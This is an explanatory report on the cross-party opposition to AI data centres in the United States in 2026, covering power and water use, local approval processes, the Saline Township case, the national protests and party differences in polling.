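# Left-right opposition to AI data centres in the United States, 2026

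## What is an AI data centre, and who decides where one is built?

An AI data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of the computers that companies use to train and run AI models such as those behind ChatGPT. In 2026, plans for new ones met resistance across the United States from Republicans, Democrats, and people well to the left and right of both parties. Levy (2026), in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, an Associated Press report that PBS republished in August, wrote that two years earlier few people had heard of a data centre. Much of the dispute is about ordinary industrial matters (power, water, land, taxes, and how early the neighbours found out). It is hard to follow without knowing roughly how big data centres are and who can stop one from being built.

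### Old data centres and new ones

The smallest kind in the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026), a briefing by the nonpartisan research staff of the US Congress, is a closet of servers in an office. Larger firms fill a room or a building of their own, and many others rent space in a shared building. At the top of the range are "hyperscale" data centres, which companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle build or rent. Industry analysts usually reserve the word for sites with at least 5,000 servers, 10,000 square feet of floor and a power rating above 100 megawatts. (The floor-space threshold is low, about the size of a small supermarket. Power is the figure that matters.)

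Ordinary computing runs on central processing units, which draw between 150 and 350 watts each in a data centre. AI training runs on graphics processing units, which do many calculations at once and can draw 350 to 700 watts each. A training run may link hundreds or more and keep them near full power for long stretches. Practically all of that electricity becomes heat. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a briefing for Congress, attributes roughly half of a data centre's electricity use to computing equipment and another 40 per cent to cooling. The cooling share looks high for the newest sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes that everything other than computing adds only about 20 per cent to the power used for computing at a Google or Amazon site, and 40 per cent elsewhere.

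Watts measure how fast a machine uses electricity. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. The Congressional Research Service converted these into homes using the average US household's consumption of 10,566 kilowatt-hours a year, equivalent to a steady 1.2 kilowatts. At that rate, 100 MW would supply about 80,000 homes and a gigawatt about 800,000.

An ordinary business looking for data-centre space wants between 0.5 and 3 MW, according to *Data center demand exceeds expectations as H1 2026 absorption hits record* (Steele, 2026), a release from the property firm JLL. The largest AI site running in November 2026, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 MW for its computers alone, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Microsoft's campus in Wisconsin should pass 2,200 MW in 2028.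 The research group Epoch AI works out the figures for these two sites partly from satellite pictures of cooling equipment, and expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The figures are for capacity, and sites do not always run at full capacity.

### How much is going up

Levy reported that Oracle, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft expected to put more than $700 billion into US data centres in 2026, but that figure probably includes other spending. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) added up what all of them except Oracle had told investors to expect, and reached $720–740 billion. That total covers all capital spending, including spending in other countries and on Amazon's warehouses, so the share for US data centres must be smaller. Spending is clearly growing, though. In *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*,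 Chang (2026) put the four companies' 2026 total at nearly three times the 2024 level.

Counts of capacity under construction differ even more. Steele, for JLL, gives 66 GW for North America in mid-2026. CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026), published by a rival property firm in the same month, gives about 7.5 GW. Most of the gap comes from what each firm counts. CBRE covers eight established markets, such as northern Virginia and Dallas, while 77 per cent of JLL's total is in newer ones, such as West Texas, Ohio and Louisiana. JLL also includes 28 GW that companies are building for their own use. Neither figure is much use without knowing what it covers, and both firms make money from this market.

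Data centres used 4.7 per cent of US electricity in 2024, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, which Lawson and colleagues cite. The report, a study for the Department of Energy, projects a share of 9.5 to 15.3 per cent by 2030. The width of that range suggests how little anyone knows about demand in 2030. Developers announce more data centres than they build, and Lawson and colleagues also quote a Goldman Sachs estimate that only 50 to 60 per cent of the capacity due in the next year or two will open on time.

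### Why developers went to the country

Older data centres were built where fibre-optic cable and electricity were both readily available, around Silicon Valley and Washington, DC. Guillaud (2026), in *De l'opposition d'extrême-droite aux data centers en Amérique*, citing a *Wired* article by Molly Taft, says people could live beside one without knowing it. Seets and Radde (2026), in *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, an analysis for the Pew Research Center, counted more than 3,000 operating data centres and more than 1,500 in development. They found that 87 per cent of operating centres are in urban areas, while 67 per cent of planned ones are in rural areas and 39 per cent are in counties that have none today. The exact rural share depends on the definition of rural. The Daily Yonder, a news site about rural America, points out that Pew's definition is slightly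 broader than its own, but that difference is too small to explain the shift.

Developers choose rural sites partly for the land, since a campus of several hundred acres does not fit in a suburb. Power is a bigger reason. *The Rural Data Center Boom Comes Into Focus*, from the trade publication Data Center Frontier, ranks available electricity above network delay as the main factor in choosing a site. In the older hubs, the wait for a grid connection has grown longer than developers will accept. Some rural officials also want the business. The head of Georgia's chamber of commerce told Mathur and Sharma (*Data centers are expensive, unpopular*, 2026) that a community in the south of the state had lost its biggest employer and 70 per cent of its tax base and was now recruiting a data centre.

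### Who approves what

No single agency in Utah approves a data center, according to the Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026), a handout for state lawmakers. Other states divide the approvals differently, but Utah's list gives a good idea of what they involve and how unevenly the public gets a say in them.

| Approval | Who decides in Utah | What the public gets |
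|---|---|---|
| Rezoning of land | City or county | A public hearing |
| A project that already fits the zoning | City or county staff | Generally no hearing |
| Contract for a very large power supply | Public Service Commission, for some arrangements | A public file, with no required notice or comment period for the project |
| Air permit, often for backup generators | Division of Air Quality | At least 30 days to comment |
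| New or changed water rights | Division of Water Rights | 20 days to protest |
| Direct discharge into rivers or groundwater | Division of Water Quality | Generally at least 30 days to comment |

Where the zoning already allows a data centre, approval is "by right", so a project that meets the written criteria goes through without a special permit. The AI Now Institute's *Establish Conditional Use Permits*, a guide for people who want tighter local control, says many jurisdictions currently work this way and criticises the arrangement for leaving local governments unable to attach conditions. Where the land needs rezoning, approval can be slow. The Maryland Tech Council's *Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026) allows 12 to 24 months for rezoning and another 12 to 18 for the preliminary plan.

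### One project: Saline Township, Michigan

Saline Township is a farming community of 2,277 people near Ann Arbor. In 2025 the developer Related Digital proposed a 1.4 GW data centre there for Oracle and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. By the arithmetic above, it would use as much electricity as about 1.1 million homes.

These projects begin with a private land deal. A developer commonly pays a landowner for an option, the right to buy the land later at an agreed price if the permits come through. No public body has to approve the option. In Saline, the site was 575 acres of farmland, and its owners wanted to sell.

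Developers talk with officials next, or sometimes first. These talks can also stay private, and some developers ask officials to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which bars them from revealing the developer's name or plans. Mathur and Sharma describe how Meta's giant project in Louisiana reached the state government in 2024. Fifteen minutes after Susan Bourgeois became head of the state's economic development agency, the chief executive of the local electric utility took her aside in a hotel lobby and said he had a project to discuss.

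Residents usually get their first legal right to a hearing at the rezoning stage. In Saline, the elected township board made the decision, voting 4–1 in September 2025 to keep the land agricultural. The treasurer, Jennifer Zink, told residents that the fire service was not ready for a data centre and that building a data centre there conflicted with the township's master plan. Planet Detroit (2025), a local news site, reported that she also said demand for data centres was regional, with no specific demand in the township.

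That last argument had a basis in Michigan law, which bars "exclusionary zoning": a local government may not totally ban a lawful and viable land use if there is a demonstrated need for that use and suitable land for it. Related Digital sued on that ground, and The Livingston Post's *After initial rejection, Saline Township Board agrees to data center* (2025) notes that the landowners who wanted to sell joined the suit. Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court* explains the developer's claim that the township had in effect banned data centres, because it had an industrial zoning class that would permit one but had put no land in that class.

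The board settled within weeks. It met privately with its lawyers for more than two hours and then approved the settlement, with only the supervisor, Jim Marion, voting against it, according to The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response*. The resulting consent judgment (a settlement that a court enforces) reached the county court on 15 October. Planet Detroit lists payments of $8 million for fire services, $4 million for farmland preservation and $2 million for a community fund. The deal also ruled out expansion and restricted evaporative cooling, which uses a lot of water, The Sun Times News (2026) reported.

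In January 2026 the board voted again to keep the land agricultural, but the vote had no effect because the judgment already allowed the project, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Data center plan moving forward despite zoning change in Saline Township* (2026). The next month a judge refused to let a resident, Kathryn Haushalter, join the case.

The township had no say over the power contract. The utility, DTE Energy, negotiated it, and the state regulator, the Michigan Public Service Commission, approved it in December 2025. Such regulators exist largely to protect ratepayers, the people who pay utility bills. The commission had received more than 5,500 public comments. It attached conditions to its approval but held no contested hearing, where opponents could have tested the evidence, and parts of the published contracts were blacked out. The Michigan Attorney General (2025), Dana Nessel,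 objected that outsiders could not judge whether the conditions were meaningful without the full text.

Connecting a data centre to the grid usually takes longer than getting it approved. *Data Center Zoning & Land Use Considerations*, from AGC, the building contractors' association, allows 24 to 60 months or more for the utility's studies, negotiations and new lines. The utility has to check whether the grid can carry the load on the hottest afternoons and coldest nights, and if it can't, the customer has to wait. In much of the country, a regional grid operator runs the high-voltage network and the wholesale power market. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees those operators, except in most of Texas. In June 2026 FERC ordered them to show that their rules for connecting very large customers were adequate, or to propose new ones.

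The project also went through state environmental permitting. In December 2025, two months after the court settlement, Michigan's environment department held an online hearing on the site's wetlands, streams and floodplain and took written comments, according to Planet Detroit. State agencies issue many such permits under federal laws like the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act, so the federal government sets some of the standards, but the state decides whether to grant the permit.

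Construction began in June 2026. In July the township board approved a much smaller tax break than the companies had proposed, according to Michigan Public (2026). Building typically takes 12 to 18 months, according to figures in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), though a site this size may well take longer.

### Who can say no

Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group, told Mathur and Sharma in April 2026 that, in practice, only a local government could refuse a data centre. That power can be weak when a small board faces a lawsuit it may not be able to afford, as in Saline. Other townships would not necessarily lose, because Michigan has a particular rule on exclusionary zoning and no judge ruled on whether Saline had broken it.

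States have since stepped in too. On 14 July 2026 New York became the first to impose a statewide moratorium, a temporary legal stop on new projects, by pausing state environmental permits for large data centres for up to a year. On 3 August the governor of Texas ordered a pause while officials audit every data centre waiting to connect to the state's grid.

The federal government has fewer direct powers. The Federal Power Act leaves most decisions about where to put power plants to the states, and state and local authorities usually handle permits for energy equipment on a data centre's own site. Projects that use federal land or a nuclear reactor do need approval from federal agencies, which President Trump ordered in July 2025 to speed up their permits. Lawson and colleagues list two bills in Congress, S. 4214 and H.R. 9442, that would halt data-centre construction nationwide until new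 laws protect other customers from higher electricity costs.

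## Who joined the opposition, and what did reports in October 2026 say?

In October 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections, news outlets in Germany, France and the United States reported on people fighting data centres. Several of the reporters had gone to Virginia. *Protest gegen Rechenzentren in den USA* (Mai, 2026), published in the German daily *taz* on 15 October, begins in Ashburn, a town of about 46,000 where people move to escape the bustle of Washington. Mai wrote that protest was growing along with the data centres and had become an important campaign issue. For *Ça menace toutes nos ressources* (a quotation meaning "it threatens all our resources"), published in the French environmental news site *Vert* on 21 October, Thiebaud (2026) met Virginia residents who wanted a pause on new data centres.

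The most detailed of the three is *The Accidental Activists of Data Center Alley* (Quart, 2026), which the left-wing magazine *The Nation* published the same day. Loudoun County, which includes Ashburn, has 233 data centres on more than 3 per cent of its land. Quart counted roughly 20 while walking two miles of a trail there. In nearby Sterling she met Jessica Medeiros, 55, who works with young offenders and has a data centre four blocks long at the end of her street. The data centre has no grid connection and runs on gas turbines, and Medeiros showed Quart where the soot usually falls. Quart called the county's opponents "cross-partisan". They were in their 50s and 60s, and most had joined to protect their homes. By the time she visited in September, seven of the nine county supervisors had voted to take no action on data centres or substations for 12 months.

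This is good first-hand evidence about Loudoun, but Loudoun isn't typical of the country. Its residents already live among data centres, while many new ones are planned for counties that have none. Saying that homeowners from both parties are working together is also a much smaller claim than saying that the far left and far right are uniting.

The residents Thiebaud described objected because they were worried about resources. Distrust is clearest in Common Dreams' *'Halt the Out-of-Control Tech Oligarchs'* (2026), a 6 October report on campaigners in Washington state. Quart also connected data centres with the "rise of the tech oligarchs", but that was her own view, and some of the activists she met thought the public's fears "overblown". The better evidence on secrecy comes from Michigan. In Reader Supported News' *Opposition to Data Centers*, residents of seven towns gave various reasons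 for objecting, including electricity prices, house values and fear of AI. The article says thousands of Democrats and Republicans came to tense meetings because of the projects' size, their sudden appearance and the secrecy around them.

The broadest claims of unity predate October. In June, *Everybody Hates Data Centers* (Messersmith-Glavin, 2026), an article for the left-wing site Truthout, grouped together anarchists, union activists, Indigenous organisers and disgruntled Trump supporters. In August, Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) described scattered local "NIMBYism" ("not in my back yard") growing into a national cross-partisan movement. In September, *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (Neuman, 2026), a report for the public broadcaster NPR, referred to "unexpected alliances".

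It is hard to say how many people have joined the opposition. Quart cites a count of 640,000 members of Facebook groups opposed to data centres, but anyone who belongs to several groups may be counted more than once, and joining a group takes little effort. The 2026 protests are another measure of its size.

### The protests of 18 July

The first coordinated national protest took place on Saturday 18 July. Volcovici and Baertlein (2026), in *US data center protests go national as backlash grows*, reported that morning that organisers planned events in at least 125 places. The final count was 142 protests in 42 states (Reuters, *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States*, 2026). Texas had the most, with 18, followed by Georgia with 11 and California with eight. Pennsylvania, Florida and Indiana had seven each. Republicans dominate some of these states and Democrats dominate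 California, which is consistent with the claim that the opposition crosses party lines.

HumansFirst, a conservative group, coordinated the day. Its co-founder Amy Kremer was a leader of the Tea Party, the right-wing populist movement that began in 2009 to protest against taxes and government overreach. Kremer later ran Women for America First, which organised the rally that Trump addressed in Washington on 6 January 2021, shortly before the attack on the Capitol. HumansFirst calls the buildout "unaccountable" and an "unacceptable infringement on our liberty". It also says it supports an "America First AI policy", according to The New Republic, a left-leaning magazine.

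Kremer told Reuters that the anger was nonpartisan, and she has criticised Republicans for giving Big Tech a "free pass". The groups that took part asked for openness during planning, protection for resources and health, benefits such as well-paid union jobs, and a way to hold developers to their promises. Many of these demands would suit a Democratic candidate. But Kremer and some other organisers do not support moratoriums like New York's, which are the main demand of many groups on the left.

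Turnout was modest, though nobody had a national figure on the day. Local organisers told Reuters that attendance was lower than expected in some rural areas and in big cities such as Atlanta, but HumansFirst's press representative, Chris Barron, said the group was "thrilled". About a dozen people attended in Atlanta, most or all of them from smaller Georgia towns near the largest projects. About a dozen also attended in Tyler, Texas, where the protest was organised by Eva Cardona, 31, a first-time activist who calls herself a "political nomad" and was alarmed by unregulated AI. In California's Imperial County, around 50 people protested in heat above 38°C, led in part by the left-leaning Ivan DelSol.

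The July protests covered much of the country but seem to have drawn rather few people. If each of the 142 protests had drawn between 12 and 50 people, the total would be between 1,700 and 7,100. This estimate is rough, because the range comes from only three protests and some of the others may have been far bigger. Kremer compared the day to the Tea Party's beginnings, but the statistician Nate Silver estimated that more than 300,000 people attended the Tea Party's protests on 15 April 2009.

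Local meetings have drawn more people. In January, hundreds of residents were protesting in Hanover County, a fairly rural part of Virginia near Richmond, Michigan Public reported. People seem much more willing to attend when a project is near their home and a local board may soon decide on it. So a small crowd in central Atlanta is weak evidence of how strongly people feel in the towns where the data centres are going.

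In Kenilworth, New Jersey, CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power for AI, is building a data centre on a former pharmaceutical campus. The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But* describes how local teenagers began knocking on doors once it became clear in the spring that construction was going ahead. On 16 June more than 100 residents packed a council meeting that lasted nearly five hours. On 18 July dozens stood outside the borough hall in heavy rain and wildfire smoke.

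Two of the people protesting in the rain were Jennifer Wilkes, who supports Trump and, in most circumstances, his immigration enforcement agency, and Tony Faber, who runs a small anti-Trump protest on a nearby highway and wore a "Free Palestine" shirt. Wilkes said the best thing CoreWeave had done was bring the parties together. She said the mayor believed outsiders were behind the protest, but she rejected that idea and said she belonged to about six volunteer groups around the state. She had never heard of HumansFirst. Her account is decent evidence that the opposition in Kenilworth began without HumansFirst, which then set the date for the protest. It doesn't show who funds HumansFirst or what the group hopes to gain.

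### The protests of October

The next big day of protest, 3 October, was largely Canadian. In *Community rallies against the AI data centre*, a report for a student newspaper in Regina, Saskatchewan, Chiong (2026) calls it a "National Day of Protest" with demonstrations in Canadian and US cities. Protesters in Regina gathered at city hall and marched against a hyperscale data centre already under construction. They also wanted more transparency about it.

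A group called No AI Vancouver organised the protest in Vancouver. Ecosocialists Vancouver's *No AI Vancouver march tomorrow and more before(see below)* carried the group's notice of an "international day of protest against AI", with speeches from municipal candidates and a march to the art gallery. The group's organiser, Guerric Haché, told Vancity Lookout that a march to Vancouver's city hall was coordinated with demonstrations on the same day in 13 other Canadian cities.

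There is little evidence of US events on 3 October itself. The clearest American activity that weekend was the next day, when a separate campaign held events in Washington state. Washington AI Resistance's *MORATORIUM NOW* called on people to turn out on 4 October to demand a state moratorium and "real regulation" of data centres and AI. KIRO 7's *Anti-data center events planned across Washington Sunday* (2026) listed four events in Seattle alone, and Common Dreams confirmed afterwards that communities across the state had taken part. On the same day, more than 100 people rallied in Edmonton, Alberta, according to The Canadian Press' *Anti-datacentre rally in Edmonton emphasizes Indigenous rights* (2026).

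Appalachian Voices' *March for a Moratorium* (2026) advertised a series of events in Virginia from 10 to 24 October, including stops in Alexandria, Leesburg, Danville, Virginia Beach and Roanoke. The environmental group also campaigns against coal mining and gas pipelines in the region.

The July and October protests had different organisers and largely different aims. Kremer wanted developers to answer to the public but did not want a moratorium, which the campaigns in Washington state and Virginia were demanding. The Vancouver marchers objected to AI itself. The 3 October protests were therefore not a continuation of those on 18 July, and a combined count of cities would not measure the reach of a single movement.

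### Farmers, landowners and neighbours

Most of the people whom reporters quote live near a site and have no national organisation behind them. Starlet Peedle, a Republican fighting a project in Lyon Township, Michigan, told the *New York Times* that party did not matter because "we're all coming together to fight this". Futurism's *Joint Forces*, which quotes her, also reports that Ryan Wagner, who calls himself a MAGA Republican, after Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement, worked with a left-leaning environmental activist against a data centre in Kalkaska, in the north of the state. Wagner said of Democrats that "we've been foes for a long time", but that the two sides were much the same when it came to their own backyards.

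Farmers tend to talk about land and water. *In a divided America, the left and right unite to oppose*, an Associated Press report from August (Weissert and Montoya Bryan, 2026), gives an example from Doña Ana County, New Mexico, where Oracle has announced a $165 billion complex called Project Jupiter. Samantha Barncastle Salopek, a water lawyer whose family grows pecans, was standing for the county commission as a Republican, partly because of the project. She complained that local people had not received enough information and already had to cut back their own water use. She said worried farmers, ranchers and business owners from across the political spectrum often rang her, some from other states.

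Jesus Rodriguez, who has a very small farm in southern New Mexico, travelled more than four hours to protest in Santa Fe. He had given up on both parties, which he thought cared about money and not about the land. Barncastle Salopek, who wants roughly the same thing from Project Jupiter, is instead running for office.

Landowners are on both sides. Some sell their land to developers, and in Saline Township the site's owners joined the developer's lawsuit. Usually only some of the farmers in an area oppose a data centre, often those whose land nobody has offered to buy.

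### Republicans and the MAGA right

President Trump has been the industry's most powerful supporter, so Republicans who object to data centres are usually disagreeing with the leader of their own party. Some well-known Republicans have done so. The New Republic's *And Now, MAGA—and MTG, Even!—Have Joined the Anti–Data Center Movement* appeared the day before the July protests. It quotes Tucker Carlson, the broadcaster and former Fox News host, asking why he should go without electricity or water "because the machines need it". The "MTG" in the title is Marjorie Taylor Greene, who represented a Georgia district in Congress until January 2026. She had already broken with her party over AI in June 2025, when she objected that a Republican proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years took power away from the states.

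Those in office have mostly asked for limits on cost. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri joined a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, on a bill in February 2026 to keep data centres from raising other people's power bills. The Week's *The data center backlash* reports that Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida signed a law in May that bars utilities from shifting the cost of data centres onto ordinary ratepayers. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas recommended that his state's legislature require closed-loop cooling, which reuses water, and make new data centres contribute to the electricity supply. DeSantis's law and Abbott's proposals both allow construction to continue.

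Some of this is electoral caution. In June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted Alex Triantafilou, who chairs the Ohio Republican Party, saying that "we're going to have to grapple with it" as anger rose in communities on the right. The paper reported that by late August, Democrats had been the main ones racing to use the issue, but a growing number of Republican candidates had recently begun to voice doubts too. Residents had mostly come to these doubts before the candidates did, and candidates who first voice doubts ten weeks before an election may not keep them.

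### Environmental groups and the left

Environmental groups had practical reasons to join the opposition. Yoder (2026), in *Climate activists take on a new foe*, an article for the environmental news site Grist, explains that action on climate change had stalled and that activists were energised by local fights against data centres, which pollute and use a lot of power. Activists can oppose a nearby data centre, attend public hearings and work with neighbours who may never have come to a climate meeting. Some of the recruits are young, and Quart mentions the Climate Revolution Action Network, a New Jersey group that has attracted members of Generation Z.

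These groups also bring skills that a few neighbours may lack, especially in court. In August the Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group, filed an emergency petition against New Mexico's approval of well drilling for Project Jupiter. Weissert and Montoya Bryan report that the state's supreme court granted the request and barred the use of water from a new well until it had dealt with the case. The order helped Barncastle Salopek's farmers, whether or not they would ever join the Center.

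The left of the Democratic Party usually demands a moratorium. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, called for a national one in December 2025. He argued that democracy needed time to catch up with AI and that the technology's benefits should not go only to the very rich. In May 2026 environmental advocates and progressive lawmakers rallied at New York's Capitol for a bill to halt new data centres in the state. The governor imposed a more limited pause two months later.

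The Democratic Socialists of America (DSA), the country's largest socialist organisation, has played a limited role in the opposition nationally. Its chapters have joined local campaigns, such as the one against the Project Blue data centre in Tucson, Arizona, but it did not lead the July protests. The DSA and Sanders are both concerned with who owns and controls AI, as well as where data centres are built. This separates them from HumansFirst, which also attacks Big Tech but has shown no interest in socialism.

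Indigenous opponents often start instead from a nation's rights over its land and its right to be consulted. In western New York, the Tonawanda Seneca Nation has fought a data centre proposed for an industrial park beside its territory, next to woods where its citizens hunt and gather medicinal plants. Indigenous rights were also prominent at the Edmonton rally, though that was a protest against Canadian governments. Messersmith-Glavin's is one of the few American reports on left-right unity that give Indigenous opponents much space.

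Messersmith-Glavin counts union activists among the opponents, but some union leaders who normally back Democrats support data centres for the construction jobs.

### Who counts as an extreme?

"Both extremes" is a loose description of the people who have joined the opposition. Sanders has twice run for the Democratic presidential nomination, and Hawley and DeSantis hold high office as Republicans. They are on the outer wings of the two parties at most. Kremer is further out, given her part in the rally of 6 January, but she still works within Trump's movement. There is strong evidence that all these people oppose some part of the data-centre boom, because they have said so in public or put it into bills.

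If "extreme" means people who reject the ordinary political system, there is much less evidence. Messersmith-Glavin's account includes anarchists, who want to do without the state, among the opponents. Guillaud's essay on far-right opposition to data centres draws on Molly Taft's reporting in *Wired*. There is no count of either group, and little sign that they lead the local campaigns, which seem to consist mostly of residents with fairly conventional politics or none.

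The presence of both anarchists and far-right nationalists matters less than it might in another dispute. They can oppose a data centre in the same town without agreeing on anything else, so their joint opposition does not show that they share a philosophy.

In April 2026 Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis who had supported a data centre, said that someone had fired 13 shots at his house while he and his young son were inside and left a note reading "No data centers". Neither was hurt. The attack was serious, but far from typical of the opposition. Reuters mentions no violence or arrests in its report on the 142 protests of 18 July, and the most disruptive event in the account of Kenilworth is a council meeting to which residents brought cowbells and whistles.

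### Murdock, Nebraska

Weissert and Montoya Bryan's report opens with a meeting that helps test the idea that left and right have united. In the summer of 2026, people filled the firehouse in Murdock, a village of about 275 in eastern Nebraska, to talk about data centres. Conservative farmers and the state chapter of the Sierra Club, one of the oldest environmental groups in the US, were on one side, and labour leaders were on the other.

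No data centre had been approved. Tenaska, an energy company, was considering options on more than 1,300 acres elsewhere in the same county. It said it was studying whether to generate power there for a large customer, which might or might not be a data centre. Activists feared a data centre with its own gas plant. Another company, CyrusOne, controlled nearly 400 acres near the town of Plattsmouth but had announced no project. The county had recently approved a 12-month moratorium. Officials and residents were, in effect, trying to act before the developers did, the reverse of what happened in Saline.

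Judy Stroy, a fifth-generation farmer whose fields lie just outside the village, said the food supply was in trouble because so much ground was "getting gobbled up every year". But she admitted that an offer of $40,000 an acre "would be hard to turn down". Residents said that local land typically fetches $10,000 an acre and that developers sometimes offer four times as much or more. Farming had also become harder, with diesel prices up and soybean exports down during Trump's tariff dispute with China.

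Ken Winston, a lawyer for the Nebraska Sierra Club, accepted that data centres were "going to happen somewhere", but wanted communities to be able to protect themselves and to refuse them. A conservative farmer can support that demand for local control without accepting any of the Sierra Club's views on climate change.

Mike Gage, who leads the Nebraska branch of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, argued for data centres because he saw construction work and longer-term jobs in them, though he said he was personally worried that AI was replacing some workers. The farmer and the environmentalist talked about land and local control.

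The dispute does not follow the usual party lines. Unions and environmental groups normally support the same candidates in Nebraska, and most of the farmers would vote against those candidates. People took sides mainly according to what they stood to gain or lose. Stroy's remark about the price of land suggests that the opposition could lose members quickly if a developer made enough offers.

### Is it an alliance?

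In a few towns, people on the left and right have clearly acted together. Wagner and the environmentalist in Kalkaska worked on one campaign, and Wilkes and Faber attended the same protest in Kenilworth to oppose the same project. They did not have to hide their differences. As the crowd broke up, Wilkes told The New Republic that she was worried about "hardcore Muslims taking over New York City", then looked at Faber's pro-Palestinian shirt and said she agreed with it. Protesters like these have probably not negotiated a common programme, but they can attend a council meeting together and ask for the same vote.

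The word "alliance" fits less well at the national level, because an alliance would need some shared organisation, or at least an agreed plan. HumansFirst comes closest, because it gave scattered local groups a common date, and organisers from several of them made similar demands. Yet Wilkes could take part without knowing its name, and its leader opposes the moratorium that Sanders, Appalachian Voices and Washington AI Resistance all want. According to The Week, few politicians on the left or the right have backed a pause or a ban, and more prefer rules on how companies build.

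The opponents do not all object to the same thing. Cardona in Texas and the marchers in Vancouver were protesting about AI, and would presumably still object if the data centres used no water and made no noise. Some of Quart's activists in Virginia had no complaint about AI and wanted the buildings kept away from their homes, so a developer might fully satisfy them, but not Cardona, by moving a project 50 miles.

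Opponents share some aims beyond stopping particular projects. The groups in the July protests asked for a more open planning process, and so did Barncastle Salopek, in effect, when she complained of having too little information. Most of the people in this section would probably support Winston's wish for communities to be able to refuse projects. Teirstein and Yoder (2026), in *America's data center backlash is bipartisan*, reported in June that some experts were already wondering how long the issue could stay out of party politics. For now, the opposition is best described as many local campaigns, some of them real partnerships between left and right, with several national groups trying to speak for them.

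## How far do Republicans and Democrats agree in the polls?

Republicans who oppose a data centre near their home generally outnumber those who would support one. But Democrats oppose them in larger numbers and more strongly, and they are much less willing to see data centres built elsewhere in the country. Reporters drew almost opposite conclusions from two polls in 2026, and both had some basis. In July, Long and Blaeser (2026) wrote in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* that opinion had become more negative and more polarised in six months. In September, PBS News carried an Associated Press story, *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026), which presented the parties as united, based on a different poll, about AI and the environment.

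### A data centre nearby

Gallup first asked about data centres on 2–18 March 2026. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 71 per cent of respondents opposed "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence" and 27 per cent favoured it. Spotlight PA (2026), a Pennsylvania news site, puts opposition at 75 per cent among Democrats and 63 per cent among Republicans. The Republican figure equals the highest opposition to a local nuclear power plant that Gallup has recorded among all Americans since it began asking a similar question about those plants in 2001.

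Other pollsters have found much the same. University of Virginia researchers asked 3,200 adults nearly the same question for the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), but let them answer that they had no opinion. About 65 per cent opposed a data centre, including majorities of both parties. In August, *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, reported 46 per cent against and 26 per cent in favour. The 26 per cent was the lowest support for any of ten kinds of local development, including roads and solar farms.

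The table below adds the polls with the clearest results by party or vote. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) covers an online survey of 2,702 registered voters. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) covers 1,320 adult citizens. According to TechRadar (2026), Heatmap Pro, a data service from the energy news site Heatmap, commissioned a poll of 2,045 registered voters, and 75 per cent were against a data centre near their home. The party figures for that poll come from NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* breaks down Politico's July poll by 2024 vote. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC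 poll from the autumn.

| Poll | When (2026) | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, in your area | 2–18 March | 75% oppose | 63% oppose |
| Change Research, in your local area | 3–7 April | 73–76% oppose | 53–55% oppose |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, in your area | 16 June–19 July | 69% oppose | 54% oppose |
| Politico, within three miles (Washington Examiner) | July | 53% of Harris voters oppose | 33% of Trump voters oppose |
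| Heatmap Pro, in your area (NationofChange) | Mid-August | Opponents lead by 75 points | Opponents lead by 43 points |
| CNBC, near your home (Political Wire) | October | 80% oppose, 4% support | 40% of MAGA supporters oppose, 29% support |

Heatmap Pro's gap between the parties looks much wider than Gallup's, but it compares leads, meaning the percentage on one side minus the percentage on the other. If everyone took a side, a 32-point difference in the lead would mean opposition was only 16 points higher among Democrats, which is close to the Annenberg result.

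Most Republicans and most Democrats opposed a local data centre in surveys by Gallup, Change Research, Annenberg and the University of Virginia. Opponents were not a majority among Trump voters in Politico's poll or among MAGA supporters in CNBC's, though more MAGA supporters opposed one than favoured it. Only 24 per cent of all Republicans and people who lean Republican in CNBC's poll were willing to support one near their home.

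The newest poll dates from 15–17 November, after the midterms. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* found 57 per cent of 1,045 likely voters against a data centre in their community and 35 per cent in favour, which is more support than almost any other recent poll has found.

### How the question changes the answer

Some of the variation between polls comes from whether they offer a neutral answer. Gallup offered four answers, two for and two against. Annenberg also let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data centre, and in the summer a quarter of them did. In February and March, Annenberg found 49 per cent against, at about the time Gallup found 71 per cent. Support differed much less, at 27 per cent in Gallup's poll and 21 per cent in Annenberg's, so the neutral answer seems to attract mostly people who would otherwise say they were against,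 presumably mildly. Because pollsters offer different answers, a difference between two pollsters' figures doesn't by itself show that opinion has changed.

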